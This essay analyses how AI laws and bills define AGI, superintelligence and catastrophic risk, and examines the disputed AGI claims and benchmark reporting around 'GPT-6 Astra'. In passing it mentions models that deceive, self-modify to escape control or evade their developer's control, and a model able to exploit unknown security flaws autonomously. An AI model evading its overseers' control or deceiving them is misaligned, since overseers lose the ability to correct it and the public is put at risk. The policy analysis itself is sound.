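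The sponsors could fairly answer that the bill's purpose is to cover current models. A law can be very broad and still clear, like a speed limit of five miles an hour. In November Casar posted "Ban RSI", meaning recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. He has since suggested a "skinny bill" on that subject for the next Congress, but it would depend heavily on the term "recursive self-improvement", which, according to Reason, appears once in the present bill without a definition.

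A ban on possessing certain abilities could also discourage companies from testing for them. A company that tests its model for deception and finds it has produced evidence of its own offence, unless the bill protects companies that report what they find. Under the September summary, an agency would supervise "the removal of dangerous capabilities", which works only if companies can report those capabilities without being punished.

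### Fair notice

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process bars punishment under laws so vague that ordinary people can't tell what they forbid. Vague laws also let police and prosecutors choose whom to pursue. In *Coates v. Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. People find different things annoying, and the ordinance set no standard for what counted.

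Evaluative words don't always make a law too vague, however. In *United States v. Williams* (2008), Justice Antonin Scalia explained that words like "annoying" and "indecent" had caused trouble because no definition, context or settled legal meaning narrowed them. "Negligent" does have a settled legal meaning. He added that a law is vague when it is unclear which fact the prosecutor has to prove, not just because that fact is hard to prove. The Court has also long accepted that people may go to prison for misjudging a matter of degree, as Justice Holmes held in an antitrust case, *Nash v. United States* (1913).

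On these principles, the ban on destroying humanity is clearer than it may look, because a jury would know what the prosecutor was trying to prove, even though proving that a system could kill everyone would be extremely hard. "Disempower" is less clear, since people disagree about what it covers even when they know all the facts.

The comparison with human cognition falls in between. A company whose system outperformed the best people at nearly everything could hardly complain about borderline cases, but one with a system like that in the table's middle row could, because it can't tell whether the law's standard is professionals or ordinary adults. American courts tend to resolve serious ambiguities in criminal laws in the defendant's favour. A judge might therefore require the system to beat the best people, which would keep the clause valid but exempt most of the models that worry Sanders.

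The phrase "could lead to" would be the hardest to defend if prosecutors relied on it alone. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury". Judges had to imagine an ordinary instance of each crime, estimate its risk, and decide how much risk was enough. The Court said it had no general objection to laws that apply a risk standard to a defendant's actual conduct. But a jury deciding whether the ability to write good software "could lead to" superintelligence would have to imagine the future of AI research. If the six listed abilities are the only ones that count, the bill largely avoids this problem, and whether each one is defensible depends on its wording.

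Reason points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a substantial and *unjustifiable* risk, so jurors would have to evaluate the developer's conduct even if the bill defined superintelligence by a number. They make such judgments routinely, for instance about drivers who kill someone. Requiring proof of a guilty state of mind can make a vague law fairer, but it helps less if nobody can say where the line is that the developer is accused of recklessly crossing.

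Sanders and Casar compare their maximum sentence with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. But nuclear laws can name materials such as plutonium, and a laboratory can check whether a sample contains any. Congress could give AI developers similar certainty by enforcing the ban in two steps. A regulator would first examine a system and order the company to stop work on it, and only ignoring the order would be a crime. The regulator could apply terms like "disempower" with expert advice, while the company would know exactly what it had to do to avoid committing a crime. This process would be slower, and the regulator might act too late, so it suits systems that are hard to classify better than systems about to escape.

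### How two earlier bills use the same words

Two Senate bills from 2025 use similar definitions but would have much milder consequences. Senator Mike Rounds's *Senate Bill 2604* would have the Pentagon set up a committee to study AGI. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises the bill's definition of superintelligence.

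| Bill | Term | What a system needs | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 2604 | Artificial general intelligence | The potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | A committee studies it |
| S. 2938 | Artificial superintelligence | To match or exceed people across most domains, work alone for long periods in open-ended settings, and potentially modify itself to escape control | The Energy Department assesses it |
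| The ban | Artificial superintelligence | To exceed people in most domains or tasks, or be able to destroy or disempower humanity | Prison for up to 20 years in some cases |

The Rounds and Hawley bills use almost the same comparison with people, but Rounds uses it to define general intelligence, while Hawley adds two conditions to define superintelligence. A system that matched people at most cognitive tasks but could never modify itself would be AGI under the Rounds bill but not superintelligence under the Hawley bill.

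Rounds's word "potential" is very loose, since it could cover a half-trained model or a design on paper. This does little harm, because studying too many systems would waste some of the committee's time but lead to no criminal penalties. Congress later created a similar body, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, in its defence act for 2026.

Hawley's bill makes a more useful distinction between what triggers a company's duties and what testers look for. Companies would have to take part in testing for any system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and deploying such a system without taking part would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day. Testers would use the term "superintelligence" only to decide what to look for. If they disagree about whether a system matches people across most domains, they can record both views without changing the company's duties.

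None of the three bills has become law. Hawley's bill has been in committee since September 2025, and Fortune reported that the ban faced "long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. All three will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it passes them first.

### Replacing the words with numbers

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates general-purpose models without using the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence". It defines these models as showing "significant generality" and being capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". These phrases resemble "generally intelligent" because "competently" evaluates performance, and "significant" and "wide" leave open how many tasks are enough.

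Guidelines published by the European Commission in July 2025 treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. But the threshold is only an indication. The Commission gives the example of a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only turn speech into text, which exceeds the threshold but is too narrow to count as general-purpose. So officials can use the number in ordinary cases, but they rely on the wording of the legal definition in unusual ones.

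The Act sets a higher threshold for the most capable models. If training takes more than 10^25 operations, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition compares the model with other models rather than with people, which avoids the question of *which* people. The company may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may include a model below the threshold in this category because of its abilities or number of users.

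California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must publish information about their models and report serious incidents. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

| Law or bill | Training operations | What crossing the line means | Status |
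|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | Over 10^23 | Usually a general-purpose model, with duties to document it | Duties began in August 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Over 10^25 | Extra duties to assess and reduce systemic risks | Duties began in August 2025, powers to fine in August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10^26 | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| S. 2938 | Over 10^26 | Federal testing before deployment | In committee |
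| The ban's pause | 10^25 or more | Work stops until a new department sets rules | Introduced |

Engineers often estimate the number of operations used in training by multiplying the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) by the number of tokens in the training data, and then by six. Meta's Llama 3.1, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The EU's extra duties therefore cover a model of that size, but SB 53 does not. Such a model also exceeds the threshold for the pause in the Sanders and Casar bill, which Stan describes from the sponsors' section-by-section summary.

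Someone who thought all software was worthless could still do this calculation, so the threshold easily passes the extension test and counts as a descriptive measure. The company also knows the result before it starts training, so it has ample notice.

### What the numbers miss

Legislators use the number of arithmetic operations as a proxy for dangerous abilities, but a threshold based on it can miss models that have those abilities and cover models that don't.

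A computing threshold can miss capable models that took little computing to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. V3 used about 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the same formula gives 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a twelfth of Llama's total and a third of the EU's higher threshold, which Llama exceeds. Yet V3 matched or beat Llama on most of the tests that DeepSeek published.

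The gap grows as methods improve. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance was halving about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in a little over two years. Companies can also train a small model on a large one's answers, or let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. A fixed threshold would therefore gradually stop covering models with the abilities that worried legislators when they chose it. The Commission can change the EU's thresholds, and from 2027 a California agency must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year.

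Small specialised models are another gap. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for most models but only 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequence data, since a fairly small model might help someone design a virus. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but different thresholds for different dangers still seem a good idea.

A proxy can also cover harmless models. Someone might train a system with 10^26 operations that only forecasts the weather. The EU's definition would exclude it because it lacks generality, and SB 53 applies only to models designed for general output. Hawley's bill, as Legisletter describes it, covers any AI system above the threshold, so the system's developer would have to send its code and training data to the Energy Department.

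### Who makes the value judgement

A threshold, like a speed limit, leaves the value judgement to the people who write the law. Suppose there are 40 models, ten are dangerous, and legislators somehow know which models each threshold would cover.

| Threshold | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Harmless models caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| 10^26 | 5 | 5 | 1 |

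The lower threshold covers three more dangerous models and 11 more harmless ones. It is the better choice only if missing a dangerous model is more than 11 ÷ 3, or about 3.7, times as bad as regulating a harmless one. Two legislators could agree on every entry in the table and still vote differently because one thinks missing a dangerous model is twice as bad and the other thinks it is 100 times as bad. By the agreed-facts test, their dispute is about values. But it is a dispute about which number to choose, and once they have voted, both will agree about which models are above the threshold.

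The right ratio also depends on what the law does to the models it covers. At the EU's higher threshold, a company must assess risks, whereas the ban would stop its work at the same number. Regulating a harmless model does much more damage if it means a halt of unknown length. According to Stan, the pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. A legislator who copied the EU's figure because it sounded technical would be making a value judgement without noticing, which Alexandrova calls inattention.

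There is still good reason to prefer that legislators make the judgement, because voters can remove them, they have to debate in public, and they decide before they know exactly who will benefit. A jury decides what "greatly accelerate" means for one defendant, and another jury may decide differently. But legislators know less, because they have to choose a number for models that don't exist yet, while a jury or regulator can look at the actual system.

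### Is "catastrophic risk" a thick concept?

"Catastrophic" is a better candidate for a thick term than "intelligent", "understand" or "agent". Saying "The flood was a catastrophe, and I don't mean that it was bad in any way" sounds very close to a contradiction. A speaker can call a flood huge without condemning it, but calling it a catastrophe seems both to report great harm and to lament it. "Risk" also tends to be evaluative, since people talk about the *chance* of winning a lottery and the *risk* of losing their savings. Some technical uses carry no evaluation. An engineer who breaks a beam on purpose can be delighted to say that it failed catastrophically, because she means only that it failed suddenly and completely.

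SB 53 replaces the everyday concept of catastrophic risk with a stipulated one. It defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Legislators made most of the value judgments when they chose the numbers and the list, as Massey and Denton did when they defined hypersegregation.

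The law's definition leaves out some things that many people would call catastrophes. It would not cover a case where a model helped a small group seize power without killing anyone or damaging any property. It also would not cover a fraud that cost a million people $900 each, because the total is only $900 million. Hawley's bill is broader and counts serious erosion of civil liberties or labour markets as an "adverse AI incident". When legislators compare these lists, their disagreement is about which losses matter most.

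Applying SB 53 also takes some judgement. Courts have interpreted terms like its "foreseeable", "material" and "meaningful" for generations, and violations carry civil penalties instead of prison. A federal discussion draft goes further. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* lists definitions of both "catastrophic risk" and "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Testers could estimate that a safeguard cuts the chance of a disaster from 1% a year to 0.1%. Someone would still have to decide whether the remaining risk, about 1% over ten years, is acceptable, and they couldn't settle that by measuring the model.

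## The AGI claims for GPT-6 Astra and honest capability reporting

Legislators who use a compute threshold don't have to decide whether a model is generally intelligent, but two company executives volunteered an answer after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing that day with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote on X that "AGI has arrived".

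### What Brockman and Huang claimed

Brockman was more cautious than his slogan suggests. He told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*), but left it "up to the reader to decide" whether Astra qualified (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). According to Android Authority, he did not declare AGI on OpenAI's behalf and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", but said of his own view, "I do think we're there."

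Greg Brockman called AGI "almost this blurry thing" in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which was recorded before the launch. He guessed that the model before Astra, Astra itself or the model after it would cross most people's threshold for AGI. OpenAI's written announcement never called Astra AGI.

Huang said without qualification that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) explains that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, the company that built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the city "the birthplace of AGI". Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. Huang therefore had a lot to gain from people believing him, though that does not make him wrong.

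In March he had told the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI meant the ability to create a $1 billion company, as Roytburg (2026) recalls in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. His September post didn't mention that standard, and nobody had shown that Astra could meet it.

The AGI Society, which is connected with a research conference and a journal on the subject, examined both claims a week after the launch. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) found that neither man had specified "a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". The Next Web writes that Brockman did use a definition, OpenAI's, which is systems generally smarter than humans. But the remarks reporters quoted contain no definition, and he invited readers to apply their own, so the AGI Society seems to be right.

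Since no test of AGI is generally accepted, the AGI Society compared Astra with a long list of proposals. Some are decades old, such as Turing's imitation game and Nils Nilsson's employment test of whether a machine can do the jobs people are paid for. Others need a body, such as the coffee test, in which a robot must make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. For the imitation game and the Lovelace test, which requires a machine to create something its designers can't explain, the evidence came from earlier GPT models. Nobody had tested Astra directly on several of the other abilities.

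Astra's own results were uneven. OpenAI reported scores of 97.6% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. The AGI Society also warned against crediting Astra with what other systems had done. OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem within days of the AGI claims, but a stronger internal model had found the proof, and Astra helped formalise and check it.

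### How ARC-AGI-3 works

ARC-AGI-3, the third benchmark in the series that began with Chollet's puzzles, featured most in the argument. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes it as a set of unfamiliar turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to try things, work out the rules, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

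The benchmark measures both whether a system finishes and how efficiently it learns. ARC Prize counts actions, so a program that tries thousands of moves until something works does worse than one that understands the game after ten. To set a human baseline, it tested about 500 members of the public not chosen for their skill at puzzles. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. If 100 people tried a level and only 40 finished, the baseline would be the median for those 40, which makes it harder to beat on difficult levels than an average of everyone who tried.

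ARC Prize ran Astra with two harnesses, the software around a model that controls what information it receives and what it can do. With the standard harness, the model carries from one request to the next only the notes it writes. The second, an adapter, also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long conversations so that they fit in the model's context window.

Suppose Astra works out that a lever turns a wall, but only when the player stands to the left of it, and writes down just "lever turns wall". With the standard harness, it may have to rediscover where the player must stand, but with the adapter it can still use the reasoning that led to the note.

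| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The choice of harness affected Astra's score far more than the reasoning setting did. With the adapter and reasoning set to "none", Astra scored 34 points higher than at maximum effort without it. The best adapter run also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098.

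Both scores are legitimate, the 62.7% with the standard harness and the 99.9% with the adapter. A person playing these games remembers what she was thinking a moment ago, so the adapter arguably gives the fairer comparison with people. OpenAI did not design it for this benchmark, and other developers can use the same features. But the standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because it treats every model the same way. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and now reports both scores.

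A good harness can help other models too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. Anyone who treats a near-perfect score as the mark of AGI would have to consider calling Opus 5 AGI too.

Astra was more efficient than most people would have expected. With the adapter at maximum effort, it needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Before the benchmark's launch, ARC Prize had predicted that AI would keep needing more actions than people even when it solved a game. ARC Prize acknowledges that Astra surpassed people by this measure.

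OpenAI's next models had little room to improve on GPT-6 Astra's score with the harness adapted for OpenAI's models. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with that harness and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). The two versions now differ much only in their scores with the standard harness.

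### Which statements describe and which give a verdict

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and in September it wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do.

The statements made about Astra differ in what it would take to show that they are wrong.

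| Statement | Kind | What could show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness | Description | Running the test again |
| Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, with the adapter | Description | Counting the actions again |
| Astra effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark" (Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize) | Verdict with a stated standard | A mistake in the count, or a good reason to reject the baseline |
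| Astra is "the world's most intelligent and aligned model" (OpenAI) | Verdict without a single standard | Unclear: it trailed Claude Fable 5.1 on one independent index, by 61.2 to 65.7 |
| "AGI has arrived" (Huang) | Verdict without a standard | Nothing, until he explains what he means |

Giving a verdict is legitimate. A doctor who tells a patient that he is fit to drive goes beyond the eyesight measurements, but the patient can look up the standard. "Astra is generally intelligent" could become what Alexandrova calls a mixed claim, partly empirical and partly dependent on a value judgement, once the speaker says which abilities count, but Huang didn't specify them in the post.

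The September dispute is a clear case under the agreed-facts test, because people accepted the same scores but disagreed about whether to apply the word "AGI". Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", while Brockman thought OpenAI had achieved it. They may have had different definitions in mind. They may also have wanted different amounts of evidence, which can divide people who share a definition.

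### How much evidence is enough

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid value judgements when they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so they have to decide when the evidence is strong enough, and that decision should depend on how bad it would be to be wrong. Rudner compared a drug that might contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with a batch of belt buckles that might be faulty. We should want much stronger evidence that the drug is safe than that the buckles are sound. Philosophers call the chance of making such a mistake inductive risk.

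Suppose accepting a false claim does harm F and rejecting a true one does harm M. If the claim has probability p of being true, accepting it has an expected harm of (1 − p) × F, and rejecting it has an expected harm of p × M. Accepting is better when p is greater than F ÷ (F + M).

Take the claim that a new system can do most office work without supervision, and suppose that the evidence makes it 80% likely.

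| Who has to decide | Which mistake is worse | Probability needed | Decision at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A firm that can cheaply check the work | Neither | 50% | Accept |
| A hospital that would stop checking prescriptions | Wrongly accepting, by 19 times | 95% | Don't accept |
| A government preparing for job losses | Wrongly rejecting, by 9 times | 10% | Accept |

All three could be acting sensibly. A company that simply announces "AGI" makes one decision for all of them, and the hospital may trust the system too much because of a headline the government was right to take seriously.

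Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't have to accept hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. This is a good model for capability reports, since OpenAI can't know how serious a mistake would be for every customer. But Heather Douglas showed in a 2000 paper on dioxin that values can still enter earlier, when researchers classify the evidence. Pathologists looking at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. A researcher who counts borderline cases as tumours will miss fewer dangers but raise more false alarms.

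AI evaluators face the same problem when they grade answers. On ARC-AGI-3, a program can check whether a player finished a level, so there is little to dispute. But when graders have to decide whether a vague answer is a hallucination (a confident falsehood), strict and lenient graders will report different hallucination rates.

Douglas also argued that values can help decide how much evidence is enough but can't count as evidence themselves. A safety researcher may reasonably want less proof before warning people about a possibly dangerous model. But the usefulness of a warning isn't evidence that the model is dangerous, just as a chip company's prospect of higher sales isn't evidence that AGI has arrived.

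The argument from inductive risk doesn't show that general intelligence is a thick concept, because the same argument applies to claims about belt buckles. It also can't help assess Huang's claim until someone defines AGI, because nobody can estimate how probable a claim is without knowing what would make it true.

### Two ways to mislead

Someone who announces AGI without stating a standard for it leaves every listener to supply one. An investor may hear that the model can replace most workers, while a worried parent may hear that it can outwit everybody. If either turns out to be wrong, the speaker can say he meant something else. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes a reply in which the critic Gary Marcus accused Huang of offering "no evidence and no definitions".

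People can also mislead by raising the standard whenever a system meets it. The consulting firm Forrester thinks Marcus does this. He helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but answered Huang with a list of ten tasks he had drawn up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours, laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Marcus and Brundage treat success at eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality.

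Forrester has a point about the screenplay. Hardly any well-educated adults could write one, and Chen and his co-authors had already objected in *Nature* to requiring machines to do what few people can. But Marcus and Brundage published their list in December 2024, as part of a bet, so they can't have written it to exclude Astra. A better complaint is that Marcus has endorsed two standards and can choose the harder one.

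Adopting a new test after a machine passes the old one is not always moving the goalposts. Many people once assumed that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. Deep Blue beat him but could do nothing else, which showed that the assumption was wrong, so it was reasonable to stop using chess as a test. ARC Prize also keeps building harder benchmarks, but it said in advance that solving this one would not be enough to show general intelligence.

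It helps to separate what AGI requires from what would be enough for it. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. If AGI requires everything an eight-year-old can do, one such failure shows that Astra isn't AGI, but even a thousand successes wouldn't show that it is. A critic who only names requirements can keep finding new ones forever, so she should also say what would convince her.

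The fairest way to prevent both problems is to write down the standard before seeing the results, and to keep reporting results on it even after adopting a new one. Huang could have written that Astra had not yet created a $1 billion company but that he now preferred a different test. Readers could then have judged whether his reason for changing was good.

### Sales talk and false claims in US law

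American law lets sellers praise their products in vague terms, such as "the best coffee in town." Courts call this puffery and assume that sensible buyers don't rely on it. But a seller who makes a specific factual claim needs a reasonable basis for it, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act if the claim is likely to mislead people about something that matters to them.

The FTC has applied this to AI. DoNotPay sold what it called the world's first robot lawyer. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 in a settlement announced in 2024. In 2025 the FTC took action against Workado, which had advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that it was right only 53% of the time on general text.

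The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) protects investors in much the same way. In January 2025 it found that Presto Automation had misled investors about a voice system for drive-through restaurants. Presto had claimed that the system removed the need for people to take orders, when most orders still needed human help. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he raised over $42 million by claiming that AI completed purchases, when contract workers were entering them by hand.

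"We have AGI" gives a regulator much less to check than these cases did. On its own in a social media post, it is probably puffery or opinion, and anyone suing Nvidia's chief executive would find it hard to show that investors relied on it. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after the post.

Surrounding claims can turn a vague slogan into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery by itself, but became a misleading factual claim when Papa John's used it alongside misleading advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost, because it hadn't shown that the claim affected what people bought. A company that told customers "We have AGI, so you can dismiss your accounts department" would likewise be making a testable claim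 about accounting.

Calling a claim about AGI a personal opinion gives only partial legal protection. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled on opinions stated in documents that companies file when they sell shares. It held that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it formed the opinion. The Court's example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having asked a lawyer.

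This could matter for OpenAI, which may sell shares to the public in 2027. Tech Trenches points out that OpenAI published no Astra result on GDPval, its own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. The missing result doesn't show that Astra did poorly. But if a company told investors it believed it had AGI while withholding poor scores on its own test of paid work, it would be in much more trouble than Huang is likely to face for his post.

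The law therefore gives companies a slightly perverse incentive to make grand claims about general intelligence, which usually can't get them sued, rather than precise claims about bookkeeping that can. Companies that want people to believe them will have to do more than the law requires.

### An honest version of the announcement

OpenAI wrote in its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". The results table compared this with 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. A footnote explained that Astra had run with OpenAI's own harness, but not that Sol's score came from the standard one. The Next Web gives the like-for-like comparison as 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

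An honest report of the same result could look like this.

| Item | Report |
|---|---|
| System | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026. The version in ChatGPT may behave slightly differently. |
| Test | ARC-AGI-3, semi-private set: unfamiliar games with no instructions. ARC Prize ran the test. |
| Setup | Standard: the model keeps only its written notes. Adapter: it also keeps its earlier reasoning. Each score is the best of six effort settings. |
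| Comparison group | About 500 members of the public. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. |
| Result | 62.7% standard, 99.9% with the adapter. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% standard. With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels. |
| Failures | Astra missed more than a third of the available score on the standard setup, and 82.5% of it at low effort. The games don't test open-ended work. On AutomationBench, a test of office work, Astra scored 41.4%. |
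| Verdict and standard | With the adapter, Astra learns these games at least as efficiently as a typical person who completes them. This does not show that it can acquire any skill a human can, which is ARC Prize's standard for AGI. |

The report is longer than the original sentence, but a company could put the verdict in the headline and the rest below it. Most of the information was already public. OpenAI had published its effort policy and a footnote on the harness, and ARC Prize had published everything else on launch day.

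The report should also record corrections. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the announcement and found that several figures had changed. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. A draft for journalists gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the adapter run at maximum effort. OpenAI later replaced this with the 99.9% from a different setting.

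OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made the changes to give its best estimates. Some of the changes favoured Anthropic's models. Vincent Sunn Chen, who works on evaluation at Snorkel AI, thought late changes were normal but wanted companies that revise a score to say what they changed about the test. One more row in the table would be enough to disclose this.

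### Whether avoiding the word hides the news

The best objection to such careful reporting is that it could leave the public badly informed. Few people know what ARC-AGI-3 is, and a table full of qualifications reads like a minor product update. If AI is about to change people's jobs and safety, they need to hear it in a word they recognise. Forrester calls Astra AGI, though barely competent, and thinks independent experts make a serious mistake by pushing the standard out of reach.

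This is an argument from inductive risk, and it is partly right. Failing to warn people can do harm, and experts who fear embarrassment more than that harm will tend to speak too late. An accurate report that nobody understands doesn't do much good either.

Plain language can describe what Astra can do without calling it AGI. "A computer program can learn a game it has never seen in fewer moves than most people who finish it" is easy to understand and roughly true of Astra with the adapter. OpenAI also concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. For a hospital or a bank, that conclusion is more alarming than "AGI", and more useful, because they can learn from it what to protect.

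On the day Huang celebrated, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. His warning would matter just as much even if everyone agreed that Astra wasn't AGI.

Journalists will use "AGI" anyway because it fits in a headline, but they can say whose definition they are using, as in "AGI by Nvidia's definition", and ask for a definition when a claim comes without one. If a system did meet every serious definition written down in advance, scientists who still refused to call it AGI would also mislead the public, just as officials would if they described a famine only in calories per head.
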